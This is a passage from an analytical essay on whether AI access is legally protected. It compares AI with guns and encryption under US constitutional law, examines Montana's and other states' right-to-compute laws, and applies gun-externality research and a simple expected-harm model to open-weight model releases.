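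A weapon run by AI, such as an armed drone or a sentry gun that chooses its own targets, is plainly an arm, but a claim that the Second Amendment protects it might still fail because a person can't carry it or because hardly any civilians own one. If the case did reach the historical step, the government would have an unusually good precedent in a 1771 New Jersey law that banned people from setting a loaded gun to go off by a string or similar device. Trap guns and autonomous guns both fire when nobody is there to decide whether they should. An ordinary pistol with a computerised sight would probably keep its protection because it is still a handgun. Either claim would be about the weapon, so it would do little for someone who wanted to download a chatbot.

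Even a successful Second Amendment claim might not secure the freedom Open Source Defense wants for technology, because the right that gun owners have is narrower. In *Bruen*, the Court said it was not casting doubt on the systems of 43 states that issue licences to carry a gun to anyone who meets set conditions, which often include a background check. *Rahimi* allows the government to disarm dangerous individuals, and *Heller* allows conditions on commercial sales. A government could cite all three to defend identity checks for buyers of powerful AI, or a rule excluding people convicted of computer crime.

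### The trouble with counting users

The common-use test is circular because the law affects how many people own a weapon. Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Finds Reasons Why Connecticut Can't Ban AR-15s* recounts that Roberts and Justice Elena Kagan asked whether Connecticut could have banned the AR-15 on the first day it went on sale, before many people had bought one. They also asked how the ban on machine guns could be valid when thousands of people own them. Machine guns are rare largely because federal law has taxed and restricted them since 1934, and their rarity now helps to justify that law. Kagan objected that the challengers' test would make a weapon's constitutional status depend on how fast governments act, according to Cruise's *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case* (2026). Roberts said that the phrase "common use" "doesn't seem to make much sense".

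This problem would be far worse for AI than for guns. Gun makers have sold AR-15s to civilians since the 1960s, so legislatures had decades to act before the rifle became so popular. A billion people started using AI within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Few legislatures could have studied the technology and passed a careful law in that time. If popularity created a constitutional right, companies would have an incentive to release products widely before anyone understood the risks, and legislatures to ban them early, on thin evidence.

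The answer also depends on whether a judge counts the users of an individual model or of chatbots as a class. A new model has almost no users, while chatbots as a class have a billion. If the judge counts only the individual model's users, the government can ban any new model on its first day. If the judge counts users of the whole class, a model with a dangerous new ability gets protection because millions of people use older models for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. It is also unclear whether those people should count, since *Heller* was concerned with people who keep weapons for purposes such as self-defence. Most AI users also send requests to a company's servers rather than possessing a model.

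The alternatives discussed in December avoid this circularity but would not help AI much. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested protecting any weapon that is a "linear descendant" of one that historically served both self-defence and the militia, even if few people own it. Rifles have such ancestors, but language models don't, unless one counts the printing press, which falls under the First Amendment. Prelogar's test would let a government ban a model whose abilities were far beyond those of others. That is a sensible test for AI, but its result would change every few months, because an ability that only one model has in spring may be common by winter.

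### When encryption was a munition

The First Amendment argument for AI also starts with weapons law. Into the 1990s, the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition, along with bombs and missiles, because foreign governments could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Exporters needed a licence, and putting the software on the internet could count as exporting it.

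Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

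*Bernstein* is weaker support for protecting AI than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The judges said they were not treating all software as expressive. The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision came. Mark and Scher stress in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the opinion is therefore not binding precedent. In their reading, Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, won protection because he used it in academic discussion, not because software is automatically speech.

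Later appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but limited the protection this gives it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech, but found the order lawful because it targeted the program's function and not anyone's ideas.

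Politics did more than the courts to end the encryption fight. American software companies were losing foreign business, and the software had spread abroad anyway. One reader of Open Source Defense's newsletter commented that encryption's supporters won by "being impossible to stop more than any legal argument". This understates the role of *Bernstein*, which put pressure on the government, but the victory did not set a Supreme Court precedent.

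### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has spent more than a decade testing how far the argument extends. In 2013 it posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, and the State Department used arms-export rules to have them taken down. The company sued under both the First and the Second Amendments. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. Without deciding whether the files were speech, the majority reasoned that a temporary ban would harm the company only temporarily, but that files posted in the meantime would stay online for good even if the company lost. The same reasoning would count heavily against anyone who asked to release a model's weights before a trial, since a developer can't recall them either.

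The first Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, which led states that wanted the files kept offline to sue. That year New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company has petitioned the Supreme Court in its fight with New Jersey, and in September 2026 the Court told the state's attorney general to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The justices rarely take a case without asking for a response, but the request doesn't mean they will hear this one. A separate injunction that the company won in August concerns gun parts, not files (TechSpot, 2026, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*).

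The New Jersey case may matter more to AI than the AR-15 cases do. A gun file is closer to a model's weights than Snuffle was, because most people who download either want a machine to run it. If the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover files of this kind, the argument for protecting weights would be much weaker. A win for the company wouldn't be enough to establish that weights are protected, because an engineer can study the design in a gun file, but nobody can read a developer's ideas in a file of weights.

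### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher put most of their emphasis on the difference between algorithms and weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, since engineers write, read and discuss them. Even specialists mostly can't interpret the weights that training produces. Mark and Scher call the weights instructions "to a machine, not a human", and compare them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, although Bernstein won on source code and the judges didn't need to decide whether object code was protected.

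The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. His argument leaves room for narrower claims, such as a challenge to a law that banned a model for its political opinions. Muffett replied in a brief blog post, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, which repeats the article's title, adds "Poppycock", and predicts that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. In the 1990s, protesters did wear T-shirts printed with a working encryption program only a few lines long, and the protest worked partly because the shirts showed how little code there was to read. A model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages at a thousand numbers a page, so Muffett's joke unintentionally supports the other side.

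Being unreadable can't be the whole test, though, because a digital recording of a song is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects it. Mark and Scher would presumably reply that a recording reproduces something a particular person chose to express, whereas the text that weights produce depends on the user's request. This reply is good but incomplete, because developers do shape the tone of a model's output and the opinions it leaves out. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics could call a language model's functional design inseparable from its ability to express things.

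A better argument for open weights relies on what people write with them. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, just as it protects what someone writes with any other tool. A government that restricts the tool may end up restricting the writing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink aren't speech. But Minnesota had singled out the press. A rule that applied to any model able to break into computer networks would have a purpose unrelated to what users write, and a judge would be more likely to treat it like the order in *Corley*.

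The First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher cite legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that the First Amendment can protect the speech of foreign propagandists and dead people because listeners benefit from it. An American who wanted to keep using a Chinese open-weight model could make a similar argument. It would be much stronger if officials objected to the model's opinions than if they objected to its hacking ability.

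### Licences and prior restraint

Mark and Scher argue that weights are not speech, but they also consider what would happen if a court disagreed, and they distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. Classifying AI research, as Dobrev proposed, would be a classic prior restraint. Courts presume that these are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This makes Dobrev's plan one of the hardest to defend in an American court.

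A rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model would be an administrative prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow it. The usual standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. The encryption rules failed in *Bernstein* largely because they lacked protections like these. Congress could therefore improve a licensing law's chances by including clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge.

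This is harder to do well for AI than for films, because a censor can watch a film in two hours but a regulator may need weeks to find out what a model can do. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is already too slow for AI, and they think agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run such a system. They openly favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. This could make them optimistic about what courts will accept, though they are frank about the obstacles to classifying research, which they also favour.

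Defenders of open models have a stronger argument under the First Amendment than under the Second. They can make it without calling their product a weapon, and it would protect them more if it succeeded, because a writer has far better grounds to object to a publishing licence than a gun owner has to object to a background check. But the argument is strongest for research papers, training code and the text that models produce, and weakest for the weights, which are what people download.

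The Supreme Court has never decided when computer code counts as speech, and no court seems to have ruled on whether model weights are speech or whether a model is an arm. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models might have led to a modern case like *Bernstein*, but Anthropic complied instead of suing. Some states have passed their own right-to-compute laws without waiting for the courts.

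### Where gun ownership is a privilege

Very few countries have a constitutional right to arms, so most of this argument makes sense only in the United States. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's governments agreed that owning a gun is a privilege conditional on public safety. Licence applicants must give a genuine reason, such as hunting or sport, and self-defence does not qualify. Australia's constitution also lacks a general right to free speech, although its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication that limits what parliaments may do. In the United States, comparing AI to guns is an argument against restricting access to it, but an Australian who accepted the comparison would naturally conclude that people should need a licence and a good reason to have AI.

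## What do right-to-compute laws protect?

A right-to-compute law limits a state's power to restrict computers, software and AI. Montana passed the first one in April 2025. The state Senate voted 50 to 0 for the bill and the House 61 to 38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). Because a legislature can list what it wants to protect, the bill's supporters did not have to persuade a judge that a model is a protected arm or that its weights are protected speech.

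### Montana's test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) builds on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. The legislature found that these include "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". Any restriction on owning or lawfully using "computational resources" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard, known as strict scrutiny, is one of the hardest to meet in American law. Judges normally uphold a business regulation if it has any reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, so the act could make many rules about computing much harder to defend in court.

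The act defines computational resources as any digital or analogue tools, systems or infrastructure that help people compute, store, send or use information. Read literally, this covers a paper notebook. It certainly covers a file of model weights, since the listed examples include software, algorithms and machine learning. Protection doesn't depend on how many people own a resource, so a new model has as much protection on its first day as one with a billion users. This avoids the circularity of the common-use test for guns.

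The act lists four compelling interests: ensuring that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy, dealing with fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping data centres from causing nuisances such as noise. The list is open-ended. It omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the preamble acknowledges that industry leaders have warned of high risks to public health and safety. A judge would almost certainly still count preventing cyberattacks or biological attacks as a compelling interest.

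The act's key sentence is badly drafted. It applies to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the quoted clause describes what every such restriction does, every restriction faces strict scrutiny. If it sets a condition, a citizen must first prove a violation of property or speech rights, and the act adds much less to what the state constitution already protected.

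The act binds the state, its agencies, counties and towns, but not the federal government or private companies. It would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, and it does not stop Anthropic from closing a Montanan's account. One legislature generally can't bind the next, so a later one could pass a licensing law for AI and exempt that law from the act. A challenger would then have to rely on the state constitution, and judges need not accept the legislature's reading of it. The act is therefore most useful against towns and agencies.

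### How a shutdown requirement became a policy document

An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The last page of the final bill still shows the title's old wording, "requiring shutdown capabilities", next to its replacement, "a risk management policy". LegiScan's summary still describes a law "requiring shutdowns".

Under the final version, an organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It may write the policy after the system is running and doesn't have to send it to anyone. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The act does not require the policy to include a means of shutting the system down, so an operator could comply fully and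 still be unable to take back control in an emergency. The duty applies only to AI that makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines.

### A different kind of limit from the one on gun rights

Under strict scrutiny, a government can defend a restriction with evidence of present danger, whereas under *Bruen* it must cite a history of similar regulation. A government that wants to regulate AI is therefore better off under strict scrutiny, because researchers can test what a model does, but AI has almost no regulatory history to cite.

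In other ways the Montana test is harder for the government to meet. The act has no list of presumptively lawful restrictions like the one the Supreme Court gave in *Heller*, so the state would have to justify even a rule that kept people convicted of computer crimes from using hacking models, though it could still succeed. Louisiana voters required strict scrutiny of limits on their state's right to bear arms in 2012, and in 2014 the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a law that bars people convicted of certain felonies from having guns.

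Suppose Montana required a licence to download any model above a certain level of capability, and a security consultant who wanted such a model to test clients' networks sued. The licence is clearly a government action, since the act's definition includes permits. The state might point out that this definition concerns use by a resource's "owner or invitees", and that the consultant doesn't yet own the model. But the consultant owns the computer that would run it, and the act also protects the ability to own computational resources. Testing a client's network with permission is a lawful purpose.

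The state would then name its interest, perhaps preventing the hacking of hospitals and banks, and a judge would readily accept it. Proving that the licence is "demonstrably necessary" would be much harder. The state would need evidence of marginal risk, meaning that models above the threshold enable attacks that weaker models and ordinary hacking tools do not. It would also have to show that the licence would prevent some of these attacks. The licence is difficult to call necessary because it would not reach nearly all the potential attackers. An attacker in Idaho or Russia could download the same file without a Montana licence and attack a hospital in Billings.

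The licence must also be narrowly tailored. A threshold based on general ability would almost certainly fail, because it would catch models that people want for writing and programming. The state would have a better chance with a threshold based on tested hacking ability and a licence for anyone who passed a quick check. The consultant would reply that Montana could prosecute hackers instead. The state's best answer is that prosecution comes after the damage, which is a much stronger argument if the model could help someone start an epidemic. The consultant could also argue that the word "demonstrably" requires the state to point to real harm rather than a forecast, and a judge who agreed would make Montana wait for a disaster before acting.

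The narrow licence might survive, but the broad one would not. Because *Bruen* left most states' carry licences in place, Montanans have more protection on paper from a state licence for software than from a licence to carry a pistol. The act gives them no protection from a federal AI licence, which would also be far more effective because it would apply in every state.

### The model bill and New Hampshire

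The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, turned Montana's law into a template. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies the law nearly word for word, with blanks for the state's name and the relevant parts of its constitution. ALEC dropped the section that requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure. It kept the policy on the list of compelling interests, so a state that adopts the template may require such policies but does not have to.

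The template made more states likely to propose such bills, because some legislatures regularly take up ALEC's drafts, as R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* points out. An Ohio House committee amended and approved a right-to-compute bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August.

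In January 2025 Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, had already proposed a bolder measure. Under his proposed constitutional amendment, CACR 6, the right to use "computation resources" "shall not be infringed", a phrase taken from the Second Amendment. The full text, in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), also forbids "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right". Neither sentence defines computation resources, and the two conflict because the first allows no exceptions while the second seems to allow any reasonable burden.

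The House Judiciary Committee voted 17 to 0 against the amendment. In its report in the House record of the New Hampshire General Court, the committee warned that unclear definitions would lead to extensive litigation, including over the price of internet service. It also feared that the amendment could protect people who prey on children online, and that mistakes in a constitution would be very hard to correct. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

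Ammon's next attempt was an ordinary bill, HB 1124, based on the ALEC template. It bases the right on privacy as well as property and expression, and it is clearer than Montana's act. The version on New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) bars government entities from restricting the ownership or lawful use of computational resources unless the restriction passes the strict-scrutiny test. A citizen would not first have to prove a separate violation of property or speech rights.

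A House committee approved HB 1124 by 15 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March, as part of a batch of uncontroversial bills. But of 108 submissions of testimony, 96 opposed the bill and 11 supported it, according to NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). On 14 May the Senate sent the bill to "interim study", as New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows. This usually ends a bill's chance of passing, although a committee may keep discussing it after the session. HB 1124 did not become law.

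That same day the House set aside another bill Ammon had worked on, which would have stopped towns from regulating data centres more strictly than other businesses in the same zone. Ammon had co-sponsored the amendment that gave the bill this purpose, but he made the motion to set it aside, which passed by 304 votes to 11 (Rayno, 2026, *Distant Dome*). HB 1124 would have held the same towns to a stricter test and covered far more than data centres. Many representatives seem to have liked a right to compute in the abstract while opposing one of its most obvious consequences, limits on how towns regulate data centres.

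### Protection for people or for data centres

Ammon defends the right by comparing logic gates, the basic parts of a computer chip, to the alphabet. He argues in Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes house while proposed data center precautions flop* that the government needs a compelling reason to restrict how people combine letters, and should need one to restrict how they combine logic gates. Montana's Senate Republicans declared that "Computation is speech" in Schmauch's announcement, *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*. But unlike letters, a program can affect the world without somebody reading it and acting, for example by breaking into a bank's computers. This difference also mattered to the judges in *Junger* and *Corley*.

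Other supporters make a more practical case. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, argued in testimony for HB 1124 that well-meant regulations can amount to bans when complying with them costs too much. ALEC's *Communications and Technology* adds that the bill moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government, which would have to justify new rules "before they can take effect". The bill does move the burden of proof, and this would help a small developer who can't afford a long fight over whether a rule is reasonable. But the claim about timing is exaggerated, because nothing in the bill delays a rule until a judge has approved it. Someone would have to sue, and the bill does not say who may do so or what they could win.

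Montana's act has the same gap. Zhukova (2025) criticises it in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* for vague rules and a lack of penalties. A business could still ask a judge to strike down a town's rule under ordinary procedures, but the result is hard to predict because the act's definition extends to notebooks. A small town may drop a sensible rule to avoid the expense of defending it.

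Another objection is that the laws correct no evident wrong. An anonymous commenter raised it in the Hacker News thread *Montana passes Right to Compute act (2025)* (bilsbie, 2026). The commenter said that new rights usually come with a story of past injustice, and asked what any Montanan had been arrested for trying to do with a computer. The act's preamble contains no such case, only a complaint that governments "increasingly propose" restrictions. A legislature may reasonably protect people before anything goes wrong. But the clearest example of a government cutting people off from lawful AI came fourteen months after the act, from the federal government, which the act does not bind.

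The commenter suspected that the real aim was to suppress opposition to data centres, and supporters are fairly open about this. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) names data-centre moratoriums and "discriminatory energy use regulation" as laws that the bill would make legislators weigh carefully. The foundation also wanted to narrow the exception for nuisances, so that a town could not approve a data centre and then call it a nuisance after an election. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists the Chamber of Commerce and several free-market groups among the witnesses in favour, and only one opponent, from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group.

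NetChoice replies that the bill is "not a shield for bad actors", because the state may still act against fraud and other serious harm. But much regulation deals with ordinary costs rather than misconduct. According to a report cited by Rayno, data centres caused most of a 75 per cent rise in wholesale electricity prices in a market stretching from Illinois to Virginia. Higher bills are not obviously a common-law nuisance, and a judge might not consider keeping them down an interest "of the highest order". A state that made data centres pay special electricity rates could therefore face a serious lawsuit. A household that runs a model on a laptop would gain less from the bill, since hardly any town tries to regulate laptops. A law meant mainly for individuals could cover personal devices and the software on them, and leave large industrial sites to ordinary regulation.

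### Freedom from interference and a right to be supplied

All these laws create what philosophers call a negative right, which requires others only not to interfere. The right to own a gun is another example. A positive right requires someone to provide something, such as the lawyer the state must supply to a defendant in a serious criminal case who can't afford one.

Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen argue in *Access to Generative AI* (2026) that access to a technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people can't take a meaningful part in society without it. They ask whether generative AI may be following this path. Popularity is not enough to meet their standard. A person without a chatbot can still find a job, see a doctor and vote, but this could change if employers and public offices began to assume that everybody had one. Access could also become common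 without becoming a legal right. Americans have no constitutional right to a telephone, but the federal Lifeline programme has subsidised telephone service for poor households since 1985.

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) wants Congress to act now. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, fears a society in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget. Landlords usually hire lawyers for eviction cases and tenants usually don't, and Frazier expects unequal access to AI to widen such gaps. Frazier also cites a finding that having a lawyer lowers an immigrant's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points. That is strong evidence that lawyers help, but it does not show that a chatbot could replace one.

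Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) worry about physical scarcity in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, because AI depends on limited and unevenly distributed energy, networks and computing power. Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* reports that they expect access to shrink as demand grows unless companies deliver AI differently. They don't want to leave the distribution of access mainly to the market. So far, AI use has expanded very quickly, but rising electricity prices make their worry plausible.

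Montana's act does nothing for a tenant who can't afford an AI subscription, and a law like it could even make it harder for a state to help. If a state with such a law required AI companies to offer a cheap basic service, the companies could object that the requirement restricted how they used their own servers, and demand that it pass strict scrutiny. A public subsidy would avoid this problem because it restricts nobody. It would not require open weights either, since a tenant who needs help with a lease could use a closed model.

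## What does one person's misuse cost everyone else?

A right to own something limits what a government may do to the owner, but it doesn't determine who pays when the thing injures somebody else. Americans have a right to publish, for example, yet a newspaper that ruins a person with a reckless lie may still owe damages.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose it. Suppose a household buys a pistol for protection, a burglar steals it and sells it, and the new owner shoots a stranger. The household had no financial reason to consider the stranger when it bought the gun. But private guns can also protect unarmed neighbours, because burglars who can't tell which houses have guns may avoid the whole street. Whether private guns help or harm other people on balance is therefore an empirical question.

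### The price of a gun to the neighbours

Cook and Ludwig (2006), in *The social costs of gun ownership*, tried to measure the net effect. Most American states keep no register of gun owners, and national surveys include too few people to estimate ownership in a single county. Cook and Ludwig instead used the share of suicides that involve a gun, which tends to be high where many households own one. They tracked this share from 1980 to 1999 in the 200 most populous counties, where 74 per cent of American homicides took place in 1990.

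Violent places differ from peaceful ones in many ways besides guns, so Cook and Ludwig looked at changes within each county over time. They controlled for nationwide trends and for local robbery and burglary. They also compared each year's homicides with the previous year's gun measure, because people also buy guns in response to crime. The gun measure had changed enough to make this worthwhile, falling by nearly 20 per cent in the quarter of counties where it started highest and rising by about 20 per cent in the quarter where it started lowest.

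Cook and Ludwig found an elasticity of homicide with respect to gun ownership of 0.1 to 0.3, meaning that 10 per cent more gun-owning households go with 1 to 3 per cent more homicides. The increase was all in gun homicides. Other kinds of crime did not clearly rise, so guns seem to make crime deadlier rather than more common. The estimate uses total homicides, so it already accounts for any that armed citizens prevented. It also leaves out suicides and accidents, so much of Knighton's complaint about statistics on gun deaths doesn't apply to it.

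Cook and Ludwig calculate a figure per household by multiplying the elasticity by the homicide rate and the number of people in a household, then dividing by the share of households with a gun. With an elasticity of 0.1, a homicide rate of 10 per 100,000, two people per household and handguns in 20 per cent of households, the result is one extra homicide a year for every 10,000 extra households with a handgun. The figure is 4 in a county with twice that homicide rate and half that share of households with handguns, and 0.3 in a county where the homicide rate is 5 per 100,000 and 30 per cent of households have a handgun.

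Cook and Ludwig value a life at $1 million, so one death a year per 10,000 households costs $100 per household. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest $3 million to $9 million, which would make the cost $300 to $900. Cook and Ludwig chose a lower value because many homicide victims take part in crime and so accept a high risk of death, but this hardly applies to a bystander. They also used surveys of what people would pay to reduce gun violence, which imply about $1 million for each gunshot injury, fatal or not. There are about six such injuries for every death, so the cost rises to $600, or to $1,800 if the true elasticity is 0.3.

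Cook and Ludwig discuss an annual licence fee of this size. Nearly everyone who paid it would have done nothing wrong, and in the most violent cities it would be high enough to act as a ban. The Supreme Court in *Bruen* left room for challenges to exorbitant fees for carry licences, so a right to arms may rule out some ways of collecting the cost, even though it does not remove the cost.

### Does gun ownership cause the killings?

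Duggan (2001) had already reached a similar estimate in *More Guns, More Crime*, using another measure of gun ownership, local sales of the magazine *Guns & Ammo*. Between 1980 and 1998, a 10 per cent rise in this measure was associated with about 2 per cent more homicides in a state.

Duggan also tested whether crime was driving people to buy guns. A 10 per cent rise in the gun measure was followed by about 2 per cent more homicides the next year, whereas a 10 per cent rise in homicides was followed by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more guns. Duggan also found a clear link only between guns and gun killings. If people had armed themselves because they expected violence to get worse, more guns should have preceded more killings of every kind.

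Both measures of ownership have weaknesses. When Cook and Ludwig compared magazine subscriptions with a national survey of gun ownership, the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. Their own measure, the share of suicides committed with a gun, is unreliable where there are few suicides. In a county with 50 a year, chance typically moves the share by about 7 percentage points. In *The social costs of gun ownership* (2019), a reply to later critics, Cook and Ludwig accept that this limits the measure to larger places. Random error of this kind usually hides a real effect instead of creating a false one, and their estimates grew when they used bigger counties or whole states.

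A more hostile paper, *The social costs of gun ownership: Spurious regression and unfounded public policy advocacy*, reuses Cook and Ludwig's title and accuses them of a "ratio fallacy". Two unrelated quantities can appear connected if a researcher divides both by the same third quantity, such as population. The paper reports that Cook and Ludwig's results vanish after a correction for this. The objection is serious, but it does not apply directly to their gun measure, which divides gun suicides by all suicides, not by population. It applies more directly to the robbery and burglary rates they used as controls.

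A footnote in Cook and Ludwig's article is at least as troubling. When they let each county follow its own long-term trend, the estimates fell by about half, and the county result was no longer statistically significant. Slow changes in particular counties could therefore explain part of the link.

John Lott, an economist who argues that guns reduce crime, estimated an elasticity of −3.3, which would mean that guns save a great many lives. Cook and Ludwig reject his data, which came from exit polls and showed gun ownership rising sharply from 1988 to 1996, while the best national survey showed it roughly flat. In a letter on GunCite, an advocacy site, Lott also argues that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns could reduce crime without any rise in ownership, because existing owners would take their guns to more places. If so, crime should have fallen most in counties that already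 had many gun owners, but Duggan tested this too and found no such pattern.

On this evidence, more guns probably lead to more gun homicides, but the size of the effect is much less certain because nobody has assigned guns to counties at random. Cost estimates of $100 and $1,800 would justify very different policies.

### A simple model of expected harm

Nobody has twenty years of county records on AI misuse, so a similar calculation for AI has to start from assumptions. Let p be the share of users who intend serious harm, s the chance that such a user succeeds, and L the loss from each success. The expected harm per user is p × s × L.

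Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, 1 malicious user in 10 succeeds, and the technology is worth $1,000 to each user. These numbers are invented. Among a million users there would be ten malicious ones and one success. The users would gain $1 billion between them, so a single success that cost $1 billion would cancel the whole benefit. The result for other losses is:

| Loss per success (L) | Expected harm per user | Benefit of $1,000 minus harm |
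|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $990 |
| $100 million | $100 | $900 |
| $1 billion | $1,000 | $0 |
| $100 billion | $100,000 | −$99,000 |

The users are the same in every row. Access goes from very beneficial overall to very harmful only because the rare successful misuse does more damage.

Guns belong near the top of the table. A person with a rifle can kill dozens of people at worst, and most people who commit murder with a gun kill one. Killings are also common enough to count, so Cook and Ludwig's figure of one extra death per 10,000 households can replace separate guesses at p and s. A government can adjust to harms like these by changing a fee, punishing offenders or tightening the law when the numbers get worse.

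Responding to misuse only after it happens works badly for a loss of $100 billion, because no offender could pay that much and the first successful misuse might cause it. A period without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, there is about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

The size of the loss also determines which precautions are worthwhile. Suppose one user in a million would misuse the system successfully, and an identity check that costs each honest user $20 in time and trouble would keep out nine malicious users in ten. If each successful misuse does $10 million in damage, the check prevents only $9 of expected harm per user, which doesn't justify the $20. If the damage is $1 billion, the check prevents $900 per user and is well worth requiring.

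This arithmetic is easy to abuse. If L is $10 trillion, a one in 10 billion chance of disaster per user cancels the $1,000 benefit, and nobody can measure a chance that small. Anyone could use such a number to justify banning almost anything. An argument that relies on an enormous L therefore needs some independent evidence that p and s are not negligible.

In the model, p and s are also unrelated, but in the past they have been negatively correlated. In an essay quoted by Noahpinion, Dario Amodei observes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner might shoot up a school but could not release a plague, and few of the people trained to release one have wanted to. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability. AI could therefore raise s for the people who make up p, without making anyone more malicious.

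Cook and Ludwig suspect that legal guns do much of their harm by passing to criminals through theft and unregulated sales, so each household that buys a gun adds a little to the danger. A criminal can download an open-weight model directly, however, and one more honest user doesn't make that any easier. Nearly all the added risk comes from the developer's decision to release the weights, so that is the decision to examine. An annual fee for each owner therefore makes some sense for guns but very little for downloaded models.

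### How much does a release add?

The calculation so far attributes every successful attack to AI, including those that would have succeeded without it. Marginal risk is only the extra risk that a release creates compared with what people could already do using closed models and other technologies. A release may also reduce a risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), broad agreement had emerged by January 2025 that marginal risk is the right way to judge open-weight releases.

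In the example where L is $1 billion, malicious users might already have a 9 per cent chance of success using search engines and older models. If a new model raises that to 10 per cent, its release adds $100 of expected harm per user instead of $1,000. A release could also raise p, because some people who would be afraid to ask a monitored service for help might ask a model on their own computer. It could raise L if the model made larger attacks possible. The benefits must also be measured against what people already have, so the new model is worth less than $1,000 to people who already have a free one that is nearly as good.

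OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares their capacity for harm with that of models already available, including open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases because it could do little to intervene after release.

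The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm will follow, since users may later fine-tune the model. It proposes that developers decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Ten releases might each raise s by one percentage point. Each would add $100 of expected harm, which looks acceptable beside a benefit of $1,000, but together they would add $1,000. Developers can also point to one another's models as the baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but a government also needs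 to track the total risk.

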